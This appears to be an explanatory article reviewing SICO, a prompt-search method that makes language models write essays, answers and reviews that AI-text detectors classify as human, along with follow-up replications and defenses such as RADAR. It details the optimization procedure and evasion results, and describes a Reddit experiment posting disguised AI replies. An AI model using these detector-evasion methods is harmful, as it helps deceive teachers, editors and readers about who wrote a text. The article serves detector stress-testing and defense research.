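# SICO: prompting language models to write text that evades AI-text detectors

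## How AI-text detectors work and how SICO builds a prompt to evade them

AI-text detectors are programs that score how likely a text is to be AI-generated. SICO (Substitution-based In-Context example Optimization) automatically builds a prompt, the text that a user gives a language model to work from. Given this prompt, a model writes essays, answers or reviews that detectors tend to classify as human-written. Lu, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023 in *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection* and published a revised version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They present it as a stress test to expose weak detectors so that others build stronger ones.

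### What a detector measures

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a neural network on texts labeled as human or AI. OpenAI trained one on output from its GPT-2 model. Another research team trained one on ChatGPT's answers to questions in fields such as medicine and finance, and this "GPT-3.5 detector" plays a large part in SICO. These classifiers do well on text that resembles their training data but can fail on other text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that they performed strongly on English news, did much worse on English scientific writing, and failed on German.

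Statistical detectors use a language model's own predictions instead of the labeled texts. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and mostly picks one near the top of the ranking, while people choose lower-ranked tokens more often. Log-Rank uses a language model to find the rank of each token in a text, then averages the logarithms of those ranks. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. The logarithm keeps one odd word from dominating the score, since a token ranked 1,000th counts for about 6.9 instead of 1,000. *GLTR* (2019) had already used ranks for detection, in a tool that colors each word by its rank so that a human reader can judge whether a machine wrote the text.

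DetectGPT, the method that gave Mitchell and colleagues their title, tests whether small changes make a text less probable. Text that a model wrote tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so nearly any rewording moves it downhill. A human passage sits on no such peak, and a rewording may make it more probable or less. The program masks random two-word spans until it has hidden 15% of the words, lets a second model fill the gaps, and does this up to 100 times. It then computes

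d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the text, x′ stands for the changed versions, and p is the probability under the suspected model. A large positive d suggests AI text. The weak spot is p. ChatGPT's interface gave no probabilities, so a tester has to use some other model as a stand-in, and Mitchell and colleagues found that detection suffers when the stand-in differs from the model that wrote the text. Lu and colleagues ran both DetectGPT and Log-Rank with a small version of GPT-2 in that role.

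Watermarking works differently because the company that runs the model has to add a statistical pattern to the text during generation. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme in which each token seeds a secret random generator, which picks part of the vocabulary as a "green list" for the next token. The model is then more likely to choose green tokens, and anyone who knows the generator can count them. If half the vocabulary is green, a 100-token human text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5, so a text with 70 is four standard deviations above chance. Lu and colleagues designed SICO to evade classifiers and statistical detectors, but any kind of rewriting can also weaken a watermark.

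### Two ways to grade a detector

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank AI texts as more human than texts written by people. On fake news generated by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, Mitchell and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.95 for DetectGPT and 0.81 for the best earlier statistical method.

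AUC covers every possible threshold, but a teacher or an editor has to pick one and accuse the people whose texts score above it. This makes the false positive rate important, which is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI-generated. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, recommend fixing this rate at a low value and reporting how much AI text the detector still catches. They chose 1% and thought even that was probably too high for practice. When they ran DetectGPT on text from a GPT-3.5 model, it caught nothing at 1%, so they had to raise the false positive rate to 20% to have any detection to attack.

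### What paraphrase attacks had shown

By the spring of 2023, researchers already knew that AI text could be hidden from detectors by rewriting it, usually with a second model, which is called a paraphrase attack. Krishna and colleagues built an 11-billion-parameter rewriting model called DIPPER and trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels. Two settings control how much it changes the wording and how much it reorders the content. With both turned up, the share of GPT-2 text that DetectGPT caught fell from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false positive rate, while the rewrites mostly kept their meaning by an automatic measure. Some of the other detectors caught little even before rewriting. GPTZero, a commercial service, caught 13.9% of the same texts before and 1.2% after.

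Sadasivan and colleagues got a similar effect with a far smaller paraphraser, a 222-million-parameter model that rewrites one sentence at a time. Lu and colleagues later used it as a baseline, calling it Parrot. The paraphraser lowered DetectGPT's AUC on GPT-2 text from 0.965 to 0.598. OpenAI's trained classifier was much more robust, still detecting about 92% of the rewritten texts at a 1% false positive rate. That classifier had been trained on GPT-2 output, so the test texts resembled its training data.

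These attacks need an extra model trained for the job. Mitchell and colleagues ended their paper with the open question of whether a clever prompt could keep a model's text from being detected. Lu and colleagues used a search procedure to investigate this.

### How SICO builds the prompt

A finished SICO prompt contains a short description of human style, an instruction for the task, and eight in-context examples, which are sample inputs and outputs for the model to imitate. The user puts a new input at the end. Most of the work of building the prompt goes into the sample outputs.

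SICO starts with eight task inputs, each paired with a human answer and an answer from the model. The model reads these pairs and describes how the human answers differ from its own, for instance in their level of detail or informality. Because some descriptions don't help with evasion, SICO has the model write five, tries each in a prompt without examples, and keeps the one that scores best. The model then rewrites its own eight answers to fit that description, and these rewrites become the initial example outputs. The human answers never enter the prompt. Lu and colleagues tried using them as examples, but it did not help.

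To compare one prompt with another, SICO uses a proxy detector, the detector it consults while building the prompt, which may differ from the one the text later has to evade. The model answers a separate set of evaluation inputs with the candidate prompt in front of each, and the proxy detector scores the answers. The utility of a prompt p is

U(p) = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ P_AI(LLM(p, x))

where the sum runs over the evaluation inputs x in the set X, LLM(p, x) is the text that the model writes, and P_AI is the proxy detector's probability that this text is AI-generated. So U is 1 minus the mean predicted AI probability, and higher is better.

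SICO then improves the sample output in rounds that alternate between replacing words and replacing sentences. In a word round, it looks up synonyms for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in WordNet, a lexical database of English. It keeps only synonyms that are the same part of speech as the original word and that a language model rates as likely enough in context. In a sentence round, according to the first version of Lu and colleagues' paper, the model itself paraphrases each sentence of the sample output, guided by the style description. In both kinds of round, the proxy detector scores each candidate in its place, and SICO chooses the one with the lowest AI probability at each position.

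After SICO has treated all eight sample outputs this way, it assembles a new prompt, computes U, and keeps the prompt only if U has risen. Otherwise it discards all of the round's changes, including any good ones, and starts the next round from the older examples.

SICO treats each position separately, which is easy to miss in the pseudocode. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a sample output contains the sentence "The results demonstrate a substantial gain", and SICO is in a word round with two candidates for each of two words.

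| Version of the sentence | AI probability (invented) | Does SICO compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | No need |
| "show" for "demonstrate" | 0.70 | Yes |
| "reveal" for "demonstrate" | 0.80 | Yes |
| "large" for "substantial" | 0.75 | Yes |
| "sizeable" for "substantial" | 0.78 | Yes |
| "show" and "large" together | 0.82 | No |
| "reveal" and "sizeable" together | 0.55 | No |

SICO picks "show" because 0.70 is below 0.80, and "large" because 0.75 is below 0.78. It makes each comparison with the other word unchanged, then puts both substitutes in. If the effects added up, the new sentence would score 0.55. In this example, it scores 0.82, which is worse than either change alone. SICO doesn't score pairs, so it misses "reveal" with "sizeable", which would have scored lower.

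The bad interaction can only show up when SICO scores the whole prompt. With four evaluation inputs, for example, the model's answers under the old prompt might get AI probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.6, so U is 0.4. If the answers under the new prompt get 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.5, U rises to 0.5, and SICO keeps the new prompt, including the awkward sentence. If they get 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, U falls to 0.35 and SICO returns to the old examples. SICO calculates U from the new answers and doesn't rescore the edited sentence itself, so an example that looks slightly more AI-like may do no harm if the model still picks up the right style from the full set.

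SICO scores the substitutes for each word separately, mainly because trying every combination would be impractical. With ten replaceable words and five candidates each, separate scoring takes 50 scorings, while trying every combination would take almost ten million. This shortcut leaves the check on U as the only safeguard against bad substitutions. The printed pseudocode has no rule for keeping a word when every substitute makes the score worse, unless the word counts among its own synonyms. U is also estimated from a small sample of generated text, so a slight rise may be due to chance.

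### Settings and cost

In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues used eight examples, 32 evaluation inputs and six rounds, with GPT-3.5 as the model and the GPT-3.5 detector as the proxy. Their figure of 40 human-written samples is the sum of eight for the examples and 32 for the evaluation. The formula for U needs only the inputs of those 32, but these inputs, such as the opening words of a Wikipedia paragraph or the key words of a restaurant review, came from human texts.

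SICO generates 384 texts to score the five descriptions, the starting prompt and the six later prompts on 32 inputs each, assuming it stores the best score instead of recomputing it. Generating the paraphrases adds to this total. Over three runs of the paraphrasing variant, Lu and colleagues paid an average of $1.04 for a prompt for academic writing, $1.08 for question answering and $0.75 for reviews. The proxy detector has to score far more texts than the language model writes, because every synonym at every position needs its own score, so a detector that can be run freely helps. Once the prompt exists, it can be reused for any number of inputs to the same task without consulting a detector again.

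The prompt works against other detectors only if it transfers, meaning that it also evades detectors SICO did not query while building it. The algorithm does not guarantee transfer, because the search tries to lower only one detector's score. Experiments are needed to show whether the other detectors' scores also fall.

### SICO-Gen and SICO-Para

The procedure so far produces SICO-Gen, whose prompt makes the model answer a question directly in the new style meant to evade detectors. SICO-Para instead rewrites text that an AI has already produced. The model first answers in its usual way, and then a second request with the SICO-Para prompt turns that answer into one that detectors should miss.

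Lu and colleagues made only two changes to SICO-Gen to get SICO-Para. The task input becomes the AI-generated text, in both the examples and the evaluation set, and the task instruction becomes an instruction to paraphrase. The search is the same. SICO-Para requires an extra generation for each text, but the original can come from any model, including one with a watermark. It is a paraphrase attack that prompts a general-purpose model, whereas Krishna and colleagues used a specially trained one. SICO-Gen has no original to stay close to, so its text can differ in both content and wording from what the model would otherwise have written.

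### A rival prompt search

*Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, early 2024) describes another automatic search for a detector-evading prompt, developed at about the same time. The prompt adds to the user's request an instruction to imitate a certain style and a single reference passage that shows the style. Each iteration tries new wordings of the instruction, which the model writes, and new reference passages, taken from the model's earlier outputs that the detector scored as least AI-like. The search keeps the combination with the lowest detection rate on 50 training inputs. It ran for five iterations with five candidates at a time. Because the model sometimes copied the reference passage outright, Shi and colleagues discarded any candidate for which more than 20% of the passage's words, excluding common function words, appeared in the output.

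Shi and colleagues select whole passages that already score well, while SICO rewrites its examples word by word and sentence by sentence. Their search also needs no human-written answers to learn from. They count how many outputs exceed the detector's threshold, which they set at 0.9, so an output that drops from 0.99 to 0.91 doesn't improve their score. SICO averages the detector's probabilities, so the same drop would count as progress and could guide its search even while the detector still catches every text.

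Shi and colleagues found a prompt that cut the AUC of OpenAI's text classifier from 0.888 to 0.549 on ChatGPT's continuations of news articles, and from 0.871 to 0.667 on its long answers to questions. Because the same classifier had guided their search, these results support the idea that a fixed prompt can defeat a detector the attacker was able to query, but they don't show whether the prompt would work against other detectors. Lu and colleagues built their prompts against one detector and then tried them on five others, which is a harder test and closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know which detector will be used on their text.

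## What the authors' own experiments found

Lu and colleagues tested SICO on essays, answers to questions, and fake customer reviews, all written by the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. For each task they compared 200 human texts with 200 AI texts. They ran each evasion method only once per text, so someone who generates several versions and keeps the best might evade detection more often than in these experiments.

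For the "essays," the model completed a Wikipedia paragraph from its first 30 words. The questions came from Eli5, a collection of Reddit posts asking for simple explanations. For the reviews, GPT-3.5 wrote a new review with a specified sentiment, using a business's name and five key words from a real Yelp review.

Six detectors scored the results. The GPT-3.5 detector served as the proxy, and the other five were DetectGPT, Log-Rank, GPTZero, OpenAI's older GPT-2 detector, and a newer classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023. The six are not fully independent, because the GPT-3.5 and GPT-2 detectors are both fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, and DetectGPT and Log-Rank used the same small GPT-2 model. The GPT-3.5 detector's training data included answers to Eli5 questions, which may be why it did better on question answering than on the other tasks.

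OpenAI's newer classifier was weak even without attempts to evade it. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that it detected 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, and calls it "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters. The average text in each of Lu and colleagues' three tasks was shorter than that. OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy on July 20, 2023, two months after the first version of the SICO paper. Lu and colleagues kept it in their results and noted that the withdrawal matched their findings.

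The experiments compared SICO with four ways of paraphrasing. Two were the trained paraphrasers Parrot and DIPPER. The third simply asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase, and the fourth gave it a hand-written prompt asking for less predictable wording and more varied sentences, the two qualities that GPTZero's creator had said the program measures. None of the four was tuned against a detector for these tests, while SICO had queried one many times. The comparison therefore measures an attacker's combined gain from that access and SICO's design.

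### How far AUC fell

Averaged over the six detectors and three tasks, AUC fell by about 0.53 with SICO-Para and about 0.45 with SICO-Gen. With 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.03, so sampling noise can't explain drops this large.

Lu and colleagues also built SICO-Para prompts with other proxy detectors. The table gives the AUC of three detectors on essays before and after rewriting with each prompt.

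| Detector tested | Unmodified AI essays | Proxy: GPT-3.5 detector | Proxy: OpenAI's classifier | Proxy: DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 detector | 0.908 | 0.239 | 0.555 | 0.291 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.789 | 0.488 | 0.451 | 0.483 |
| DetectGPT | 0.834 | 0.149 | 0.426 | 0.174 |

With the usual proxy detector, SICO-Para lowered DetectGPT's AUC on essays from 0.834 to 0.149 and left GPTZero's at 0.290. Both did worse than random guessing, although the search had used neither detector.

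Access to the target detector mattered little. Against DetectGPT, the prompt built with the GPT-3.5 detector did about as well (AUC 0.149) as the one built with DetectGPT itself (0.174). Against OpenAI's classifier, all three prompts ended between 0.451 and 0.488. The choice of proxy, the detector used to build the prompt, mattered more. With OpenAI's classifier as the proxy, the GPT-3.5 detector had an AUC of 0.555 and DetectGPT 0.426, much higher than with either of the other proxies, perhaps because a detector that separates human from AI text poorly also guides the prompt search poorly.

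Transfer was also weaker with a smaller model. Lu and colleagues ran SICO-Para on Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, again on essays and with the GPT-3.5 detector as the proxy. AUC was below 0.5 on four of the six detectors, including DetectGPT at 0.337 and GPTZero at 0.380. But the GPT-2 detector had an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.332 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the essays, and OpenAI's classifier had 0.690, compared with 0.488. Vicuna's context window was only about 2,000 tokens, so its prompt held two examples instead of eight. The experiment can't separate the effect of a weaker model from the effect of fewer examples.

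### How many texts the detectors still caught

Lu and colleagues also set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human texts, then measured the share of AI texts it caught. The table gives this share for the proxy detector, GPTZero and DetectGPT.

| Task | Detector | Unmodified AI text | SICO-Para | SICO-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-3.5 detector (proxy) | 71.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
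| Essays | GPTZero | 6.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Essays | DetectGPT | 32.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Question answering | GPT-3.5 detector (proxy) | 91.0% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Question answering | GPTZero | 70.0% | 0.5% | 21.0% |
| Question answering | DetectGPT | 40.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Reviews | GPT-3.5 detector (proxy) | 55.0% | 1.5% | 11.0% |
| Reviews | GPTZero | 76.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Reviews | DetectGPT | 25.5% | 2.0% | 11.5% |

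The most striking result was GPTZero's on question answering, where it went from catching 140 of the 200 AI texts (70%) to catching one (0.5%). On essays, GPTZero had caught only 13 of the 200 unmodified AI texts, so SICO could not lower the count much at this threshold. At a looser threshold, set to catch about 90% of unmodified AI text, GPTZero flagged 86.5% of the unmodified AI essays but 4% of the SICO-Para rewrites, so SICO did change its scores on essays. The looser threshold also flagged 34.5% of the human essays, which makes it useless for accusing anyone of using AI.

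When set to flag about 5% of human writing, the detectors caught an average of 60% of unmodified AI text across all 18 combinations of task and detector. SICO-Para reduced this to 5.3% and SICO-Gen to 12.8%. The four other methods reduced it to between 30% (the hand-written prompt) and 38% (DIPPER). DIPPER made text easier for the GPT-2 detector to catch; on question answering, for example, that detector's rate rose from 70% to 86.5%.

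Simpler methods beat SICO-Gen in some tests. DetectGPT caught 20% of SICO-Gen's answers to questions, but only about 7% of the same model's ordinary answers after Parrot, DIPPER or a plain GPT-3.5 paraphrase reworded them. All three also did better than SICO-Gen against DetectGPT on reviews. SICO-Para's advantage was more consistent, although on question answering it only tied with the hand-written prompt against OpenAI's classifier, at 12.5%.

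These percentages are less certain than the drops in AUC. With 200 human texts, a 5% threshold depends on the scores of the ten most AI-like ones, so a different sample would move it. Length may also have affected the scores. The unmodified AI answers averaged 581 characters and the human answers 795. The gap was wider for reviews, at 505 and 834, and only the essays were about equally long. A detector that responds to length could have separated the unmodified texts partly by length, and a rewrite that changed the length could have changed the score.

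Lu and colleagues also argue that SICO does better against more capable detectors. Across the 18 combinations, a detector's AUC on unmodified text correlated with SICO's lead over the best paraphraser (correlation 0.47, p = 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff). But a higher starting AUC has more room to drop, and the 18 results share texts and detectors, so this is weak evidence that SICO would beat stronger detectors. All six detectors date from 2023 or earlier.

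### Which parts of the prompt do the work

Lu and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of the prompt at a time, to see what each part contributes. The style description has some effect. They extracted three descriptions from different sets of human and AI answers, and using each to guide the model's essay writing lowered the proxy detector's AUC from 0.908 to 0.620, 0.647 and 0.766. The full SICO-Para prompt lowered it much further, to 0.239.

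Adding the example outputs before SICO had optimized them barely lowered AUC further, so most of the remaining improvement comes from the rounds of word and sentence replacement. Using raw human answers as the examples slightly helped the detector. In the first version of the paper, Lu and colleagues compared human answers with answers the model had rewritten itself, using each as examples on 100 rewriting tasks. The proxy detector gave the outputs a mean AI probability of 0.769 with the human answers and 0.555 with the rewritten ones. The search also brought the mean AI probability down to a low level in all three runs per task, each of which started from different human and AI answers.

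These results suggest that SICO doesn't work by teaching the model to write like a person. If it did, real human answers should be good examples. The proxy detector can also give a low score to language that few people would use. In one SICO-Para answer from the first version of the paper, "live" fish became "animate finned creatures", and the proxy detector gave the answer a 0.001 probability of being AI-written. The other detectors' AUC also fell, so they probably share some of the proxy's weaknesses.

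### What human readers noticed

Lu and colleagues had annotators rate the readability of SICO's text from 1 to 5 and judge whether it completed its task. They conclude that it matched human writing on both measures. In a smaller comparison on essays, two annotators gave Parrot an average readability of 3.35, SICO-Para 3.80 and SICO-Gen 3.90. They judged that 70% of Parrot's essays completed the task, compared with 82.5% for SICO-Para and 85% for SICO-Gen. Lu and colleagues call this a large margin, but with 40 essays per method, the gap between Parrot and SICO-Para is five essays.

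The annotators also guessed whether an AI had written each text. On question answering, they labeled almost the same share of SICO's answers (14%) and human answers (13%) as AI-generated, compared with 52% of the plain AI answers. An earlier version of the paper reported a less favorable result for SICO. Four annotators judged 50 answers of each kind and labeled 54% of the plain AI answers, 26% of the SICO-Para answers and 10% of the human answers as AI-generated.

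Results like these depend heavily on who is reading. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI. Four people who did not use language models for writing did about as well as chance, labeling 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used language models for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

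The 300 articles included AI text that a model had paraphrased or made to sound human. The majority vote caught all of it, although one of the five readers caught none of the 30 articles in the hardest set. Lu and colleagues required only that their annotators had used ChatGPT before, so their figures are for fairly inexperienced readers. Russell and colleagues did not test SICO, and their readers read whole articles, while the answers in Lu and colleagues' test were a paragraph long. It remains uncertain how reliably practiced readers would detect SICO's short answers.

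The December 2023 version of the SICO paper also described a test on Reddit that the published abstract no longer mentions. Lu and colleagues wrote a program that collected posts less than two hours old, had GPT-3.5 answer the question in each title, rewrote the answer with SICO-Para, and posted it as a reply. They filtered out personal questions, such as requests for a favorite film, because GPT-3.5 would have replied that it was a language model. The program posted only in two communities that allowed AI-generated content, explainlikeimfive and NoStupidQuestions. It made 40 replies, which Lu and colleagues deleted after collecting their data.

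The Reddit test was closer to real use than asking paid annotators to look for AI text, because Reddit readers had no reason to expect it. For the same reason, it is weaker evidence about whether people can recognize such text. A reader who suspects that a program wrote a reply may scroll past without commenting, and 40 replies are too few to show anything but a large effect.

### Whether the text is still accurate

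Readable text that evades detectors may still be false, and the human ratings mostly did not test for this. For question answering, annotators judged task completion by whether the answer was related to the question, "regardless of correctness". For reviews, they judged whether the text would affect their choice of a business. Only the question about essays mentioned errors. Lu and colleagues estimated that annotators spent 60 to 90 seconds on each text, which leaves little time to check facts.

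In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why changing a computer's screen resolution, especially to a custom one, will harm the computer. Without SICO, GPT-3.5 answers that it won't, though the picture may suffer, and that the user can switch back. SICO-Para rewrites this answer in a chattier tone and keeps the meaning. SICO-Gen instead accepts the question's premise and warns of overheating and possibly permanent damage to the graphics hardware. The proxy detector gave both SICO answers an AI probability of 0.00. Both address the question, so an annotator following the instructions should pass both, even though they contradict each other.

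SICO-Gen may be more prone to introducing false details because it has no original text to preserve. The style description may add to the risk. One that Lu and colleagues list for question answering describes human writing as having specific technical details, and a model told to write that way may include false ones. SICO-Para can carry over mistakes from the text it rewrites. In one essay about a character code, it reworded but kept GPT-3.5's claim that the first two columns held 32 positions and the remaining 94 columns held 94. Two columns with 32 positions have 16 each, so 94 columns would hold about 1,500.

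To check whether SICO-Para preserved meaning, Lu and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between original and rewrite. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. SICO-Para scored between 0.964 and 0.976 on the three tasks, higher than DIPPER (0.940 to 0.956) and slightly lower than a plain GPT-3.5 paraphrase (0.982 to 0.987). The measure compares whole texts, so one wrong date or name may barely change the score.

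In *Humanized but Still True?* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and Chen checked such details directly in the output of 11 commercial tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. They used a program to extract numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks from each original and search for them in the rewrite. Twenty of the originals contained at least one such detail. Each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of these documents.

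Most of the changes were to quoted passages, but many of those were not anyone's actual words. Some were sample phrases in an advice article, which a tool can reword without making the text false. When Wang and colleagues counted only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still altered at least one in more than 20% of documents. AI systems, not people, validated the checking program, and one of the two validations found that about one in six of the changes it flagged were not real.

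The tools that evaded detectors best did not clearly make more of these errors. The correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08), so there may or may not be a trade-off. Two tools that rarely fooled detectors still altered details in 55% and 45% of documents. A separate open model with 12 billion parameters kept at least 97% of numbers and names in US government texts, which suggests that rewriting can preserve most facts of this kind.

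Wang and colleagues did not test SICO, so their error rates can't be applied to it. But their results show that rewriting tools can change specific facts even when told or designed to preserve meaning, and that a similarity score doesn't rule this out. Their own check misses changes in what a number refers to, as when advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. It would also have missed the contradiction in the screen-resolution example, because neither answer contains a number, a name or a quotation.

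## How SICO fared in other researchers' tests and against retrained detectors

At least two other research teams have tested SICO, and it evaded detectors less well than in Lu and colleagues' tests, especially detectors it had not queried. Both teams were promoting their own evasion methods and comparing SICO against them, so they had less reason to get the best results from it.

### A test on longer texts

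Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, ran SICO on the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, again with the GPT-3.5 detector as the proxy. Their prompts made the model write its text directly, so their results should be compared with those for SICO-Gen. Both papers included two nearly identical tasks, continuing a Wikipedia text from its opening words and answering Eli5 questions. The table compares the later AUCs with those from Lu and colleagues' original test.

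| Task | Detector | Original test: plain AI text | Original test: SICO-Gen | Later test: plain AI text | Later test: SICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GPT-3.5 detector (proxy) | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia text | DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Question answering | GPT-3.5 detector (proxy) | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Question answering | DetectGPT | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

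SICO still worked against its proxy, but it hardly transferred to DetectGPT. On Wikipedia text, DetectGPT's AUC fell by about 0.05, a sixth of the proxy's drop. In the original test, it fell by 0.39, more than half of the proxy's drop. Park and colleagues also had the model continue news articles, and on that task the proxy's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.50 and DetectGPT's from 0.80 to 0.75. On all three tasks, asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase its own text weakened DetectGPT more than SICO did.

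Several differences in setup might explain the gap:

- Park and colleagues asked for at least 300 words and kept only texts of 256 to 450 tokens. In the original test, the plain AI texts for these two tasks averaged about 800 and 580 characters, or very roughly 200 and 150 tokens. A longer text gives a detector more evidence to average over.
- They cut the human text, the plain AI text and the SICO text for each input to the length of the shortest. Lu and colleagues did not match lengths.
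- They used four examples in the prompt instead of eight, because longer examples take up more room, and they added the 300-word minimum to SICO's instructions.
- Their DetectGPT used a different stand-in model, OPT-125m, which an earlier comparison had found to work best, and a larger model to fill the gaps. It was better at catching plain AI text to begin with.

The proxy's AUC also fell less than in the original test, so a stronger DetectGPT can't be the whole explanation. The prompts may have been weaker, or longer texts may be harder to disguise from any detector. Park and colleagues did not vary these settings one at a time, so their results don't show which mattered most.

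They also tried the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the results were uneven even against the proxy detector, whose AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.39 on Wikipedia text but only from 0.86 to 0.84 on news. These figures are averages over three runs, so one unlucky prompt is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

Park and colleagues' comparison shows little sign of bias toward their own method, FAILOpt, which searches for a list of style instructions instead of examples. With the March model, SICO lowered the proxy's AUC on Wikipedia text much further than FAILOpt did (to 0.61, against 0.88) and did about as well on questions. With the June model, FAILOpt did much better on questions and news.

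Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built *DetectRL*, a large benchmark for detectors that includes an attack called "ICO", which they describe as part of SICO. The model compares three pairs of AI and human texts, describes what is distinctive about the human ones, and then writes in that way. Wu and colleagues left out the substitution step to avoid disturbing the text, so no detector guides the prompt. Together with a simpler prompt containing human examples, this attack lowered the AUC of detectors that need no training by only about two percentage points on average. This result doesn't show how well the full method works, because the attack doesn't optimize the examples, and that step accounted for about half of SICO-Para's effect on AUC in Lu and colleagues' tests on essays.

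### Newer models and a detector trained against a paraphraser

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Disguise Attack*, tested SICO on three much newer models: Qwen-max, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Given a title, the models wrote a text to go with it, such as a paper's abstract. The GPT-3.5 detector again served as the proxy. The other three detectors were MPU, designed to handle short texts better; DeTeCtive, which learns to distinguish different authors' writing styles; and RADAR.

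RADAR learns by competing with a program that tries to fool it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, started with 160,000 human documents and had a language model write its own continuation of each one's opening. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrites these AI texts and earns a reward equal to the probability that the detector gives to human authorship. Reinforcement learning then makes the paraphraser better at earning that reward. The detector in turn trains on the human texts, the original AI texts and the new paraphrases, by minimizing

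L = −mean log D(h) − λ · mean log(1 − D(m)) − λ · mean log(1 − D(p))

where h is a human text, m an AI text, p its paraphrase, and D the detector's probability that a person wrote the text. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, compensates for there being two AI texts for every human one. The two models take turns until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts.

Hu and colleagues then tested RADAR on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5, which they had not used in training. RADAR's AUC was about 32% higher than that of the best existing detector. They did not test it on SICO, but Zhou and colleagues did. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector caught, with and without SICO.

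| Detector | Qwen-max: plain | Qwen-max: SICO | Llama 3.3: plain | Llama 3.3: SICO | DeepSeek-V3: plain | DeepSeek-V3: SICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 detector (proxy) | 27.0% | 19.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| MPU | 80.5% | 66.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% | 39.0% | 26.5% |
| RADAR | 36.5% | 100.0% | 48.0% | 95.0% | 56.5% | 92.0% |
| DeTeCtive | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 99.5% |

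SICO fully evaded its proxy detector on two of the three models and lowered MPU's detection rate on all three. But it made the text far easier for RADAR to detect. On Qwen-max, SICO raised the chance of detection by RADAR from 36.5% to near certainty, even though the proxy's scores indicated that evasion was improving.

The proxy detector was also a poor guide. It was trained on early ChatGPT answers and detected only 10.5% to 38.5% of the text that newer models wrote without SICO. On Qwen-max, SICO's apparent success was a drop of only 16 detected texts out of 200, from 54 to 38.

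The figures for plain text come from a different experiment in the same paper, in which Zhou and colleagues removed parts of their own method. They are comparable because the complete method has the same results in both experiments, which indicates that the detectors and test texts were also the same. The plain-text figures for Llama 3.3 contain an error, since the four rates average 67.75% but the paper gives the average as 61.5%. It is therefore unclear whether SICO raised or lowered the average detection rate on that model. SICO raised the average on the other two models, from 60.6% to 71.3% on Qwen-max and from 49.0% to 54.5% on DeepSeek-V3.

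A more serious weakness is that Zhou and colleagues report detection rates only for AI text. A detector that labeled everything as AI-generated would score 100%, and a tendency to over-label could partly explain DeTeCtive's results. RADAR missed about half of the plain AI texts, so it was not flagging everything, but its false positive rate on comparable human texts is unknown. The increase in RADAR's detection rate with SICO is more reliable than the rates themselves, because RADAR used the same threshold for both sets of texts.

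It isn't clear why SICO had this effect. Odd synonyms may be one reason, since RADAR trained on text that a program had reworded to fool a detector. But Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that swaps synonyms until the text fools the proxy, and RADAR caught only 47% to 60.5% of that text. Instructions to write in a human style may matter more. Zhou and colleagues' method also gives the model a description of such a style, and when they used this description without examples, RADAR's detection rate on Llama 3.3's text rose from 48% to 99.5%. But on DeepSeek-V3's text, the same description lowered the rate from 56.5% to 45.5%.

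### Adding a detector trained on SICO text

The simplest defense is to train a detector on SICO text. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 SICO texts, which they made by rewriting GPT-2 output with three SICO-Para prompts not used in the attack. Training a single detector on both SICO text and plain AI text had made it worse at catching plain AI text, so they ran the new detector alongside the existing GPT-2 detector and took the higher of the two scores.

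| Task | Text | AUC of GPT-2 detector alone | AUC of both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | SICO-Para | 0.332 | 0.762 |
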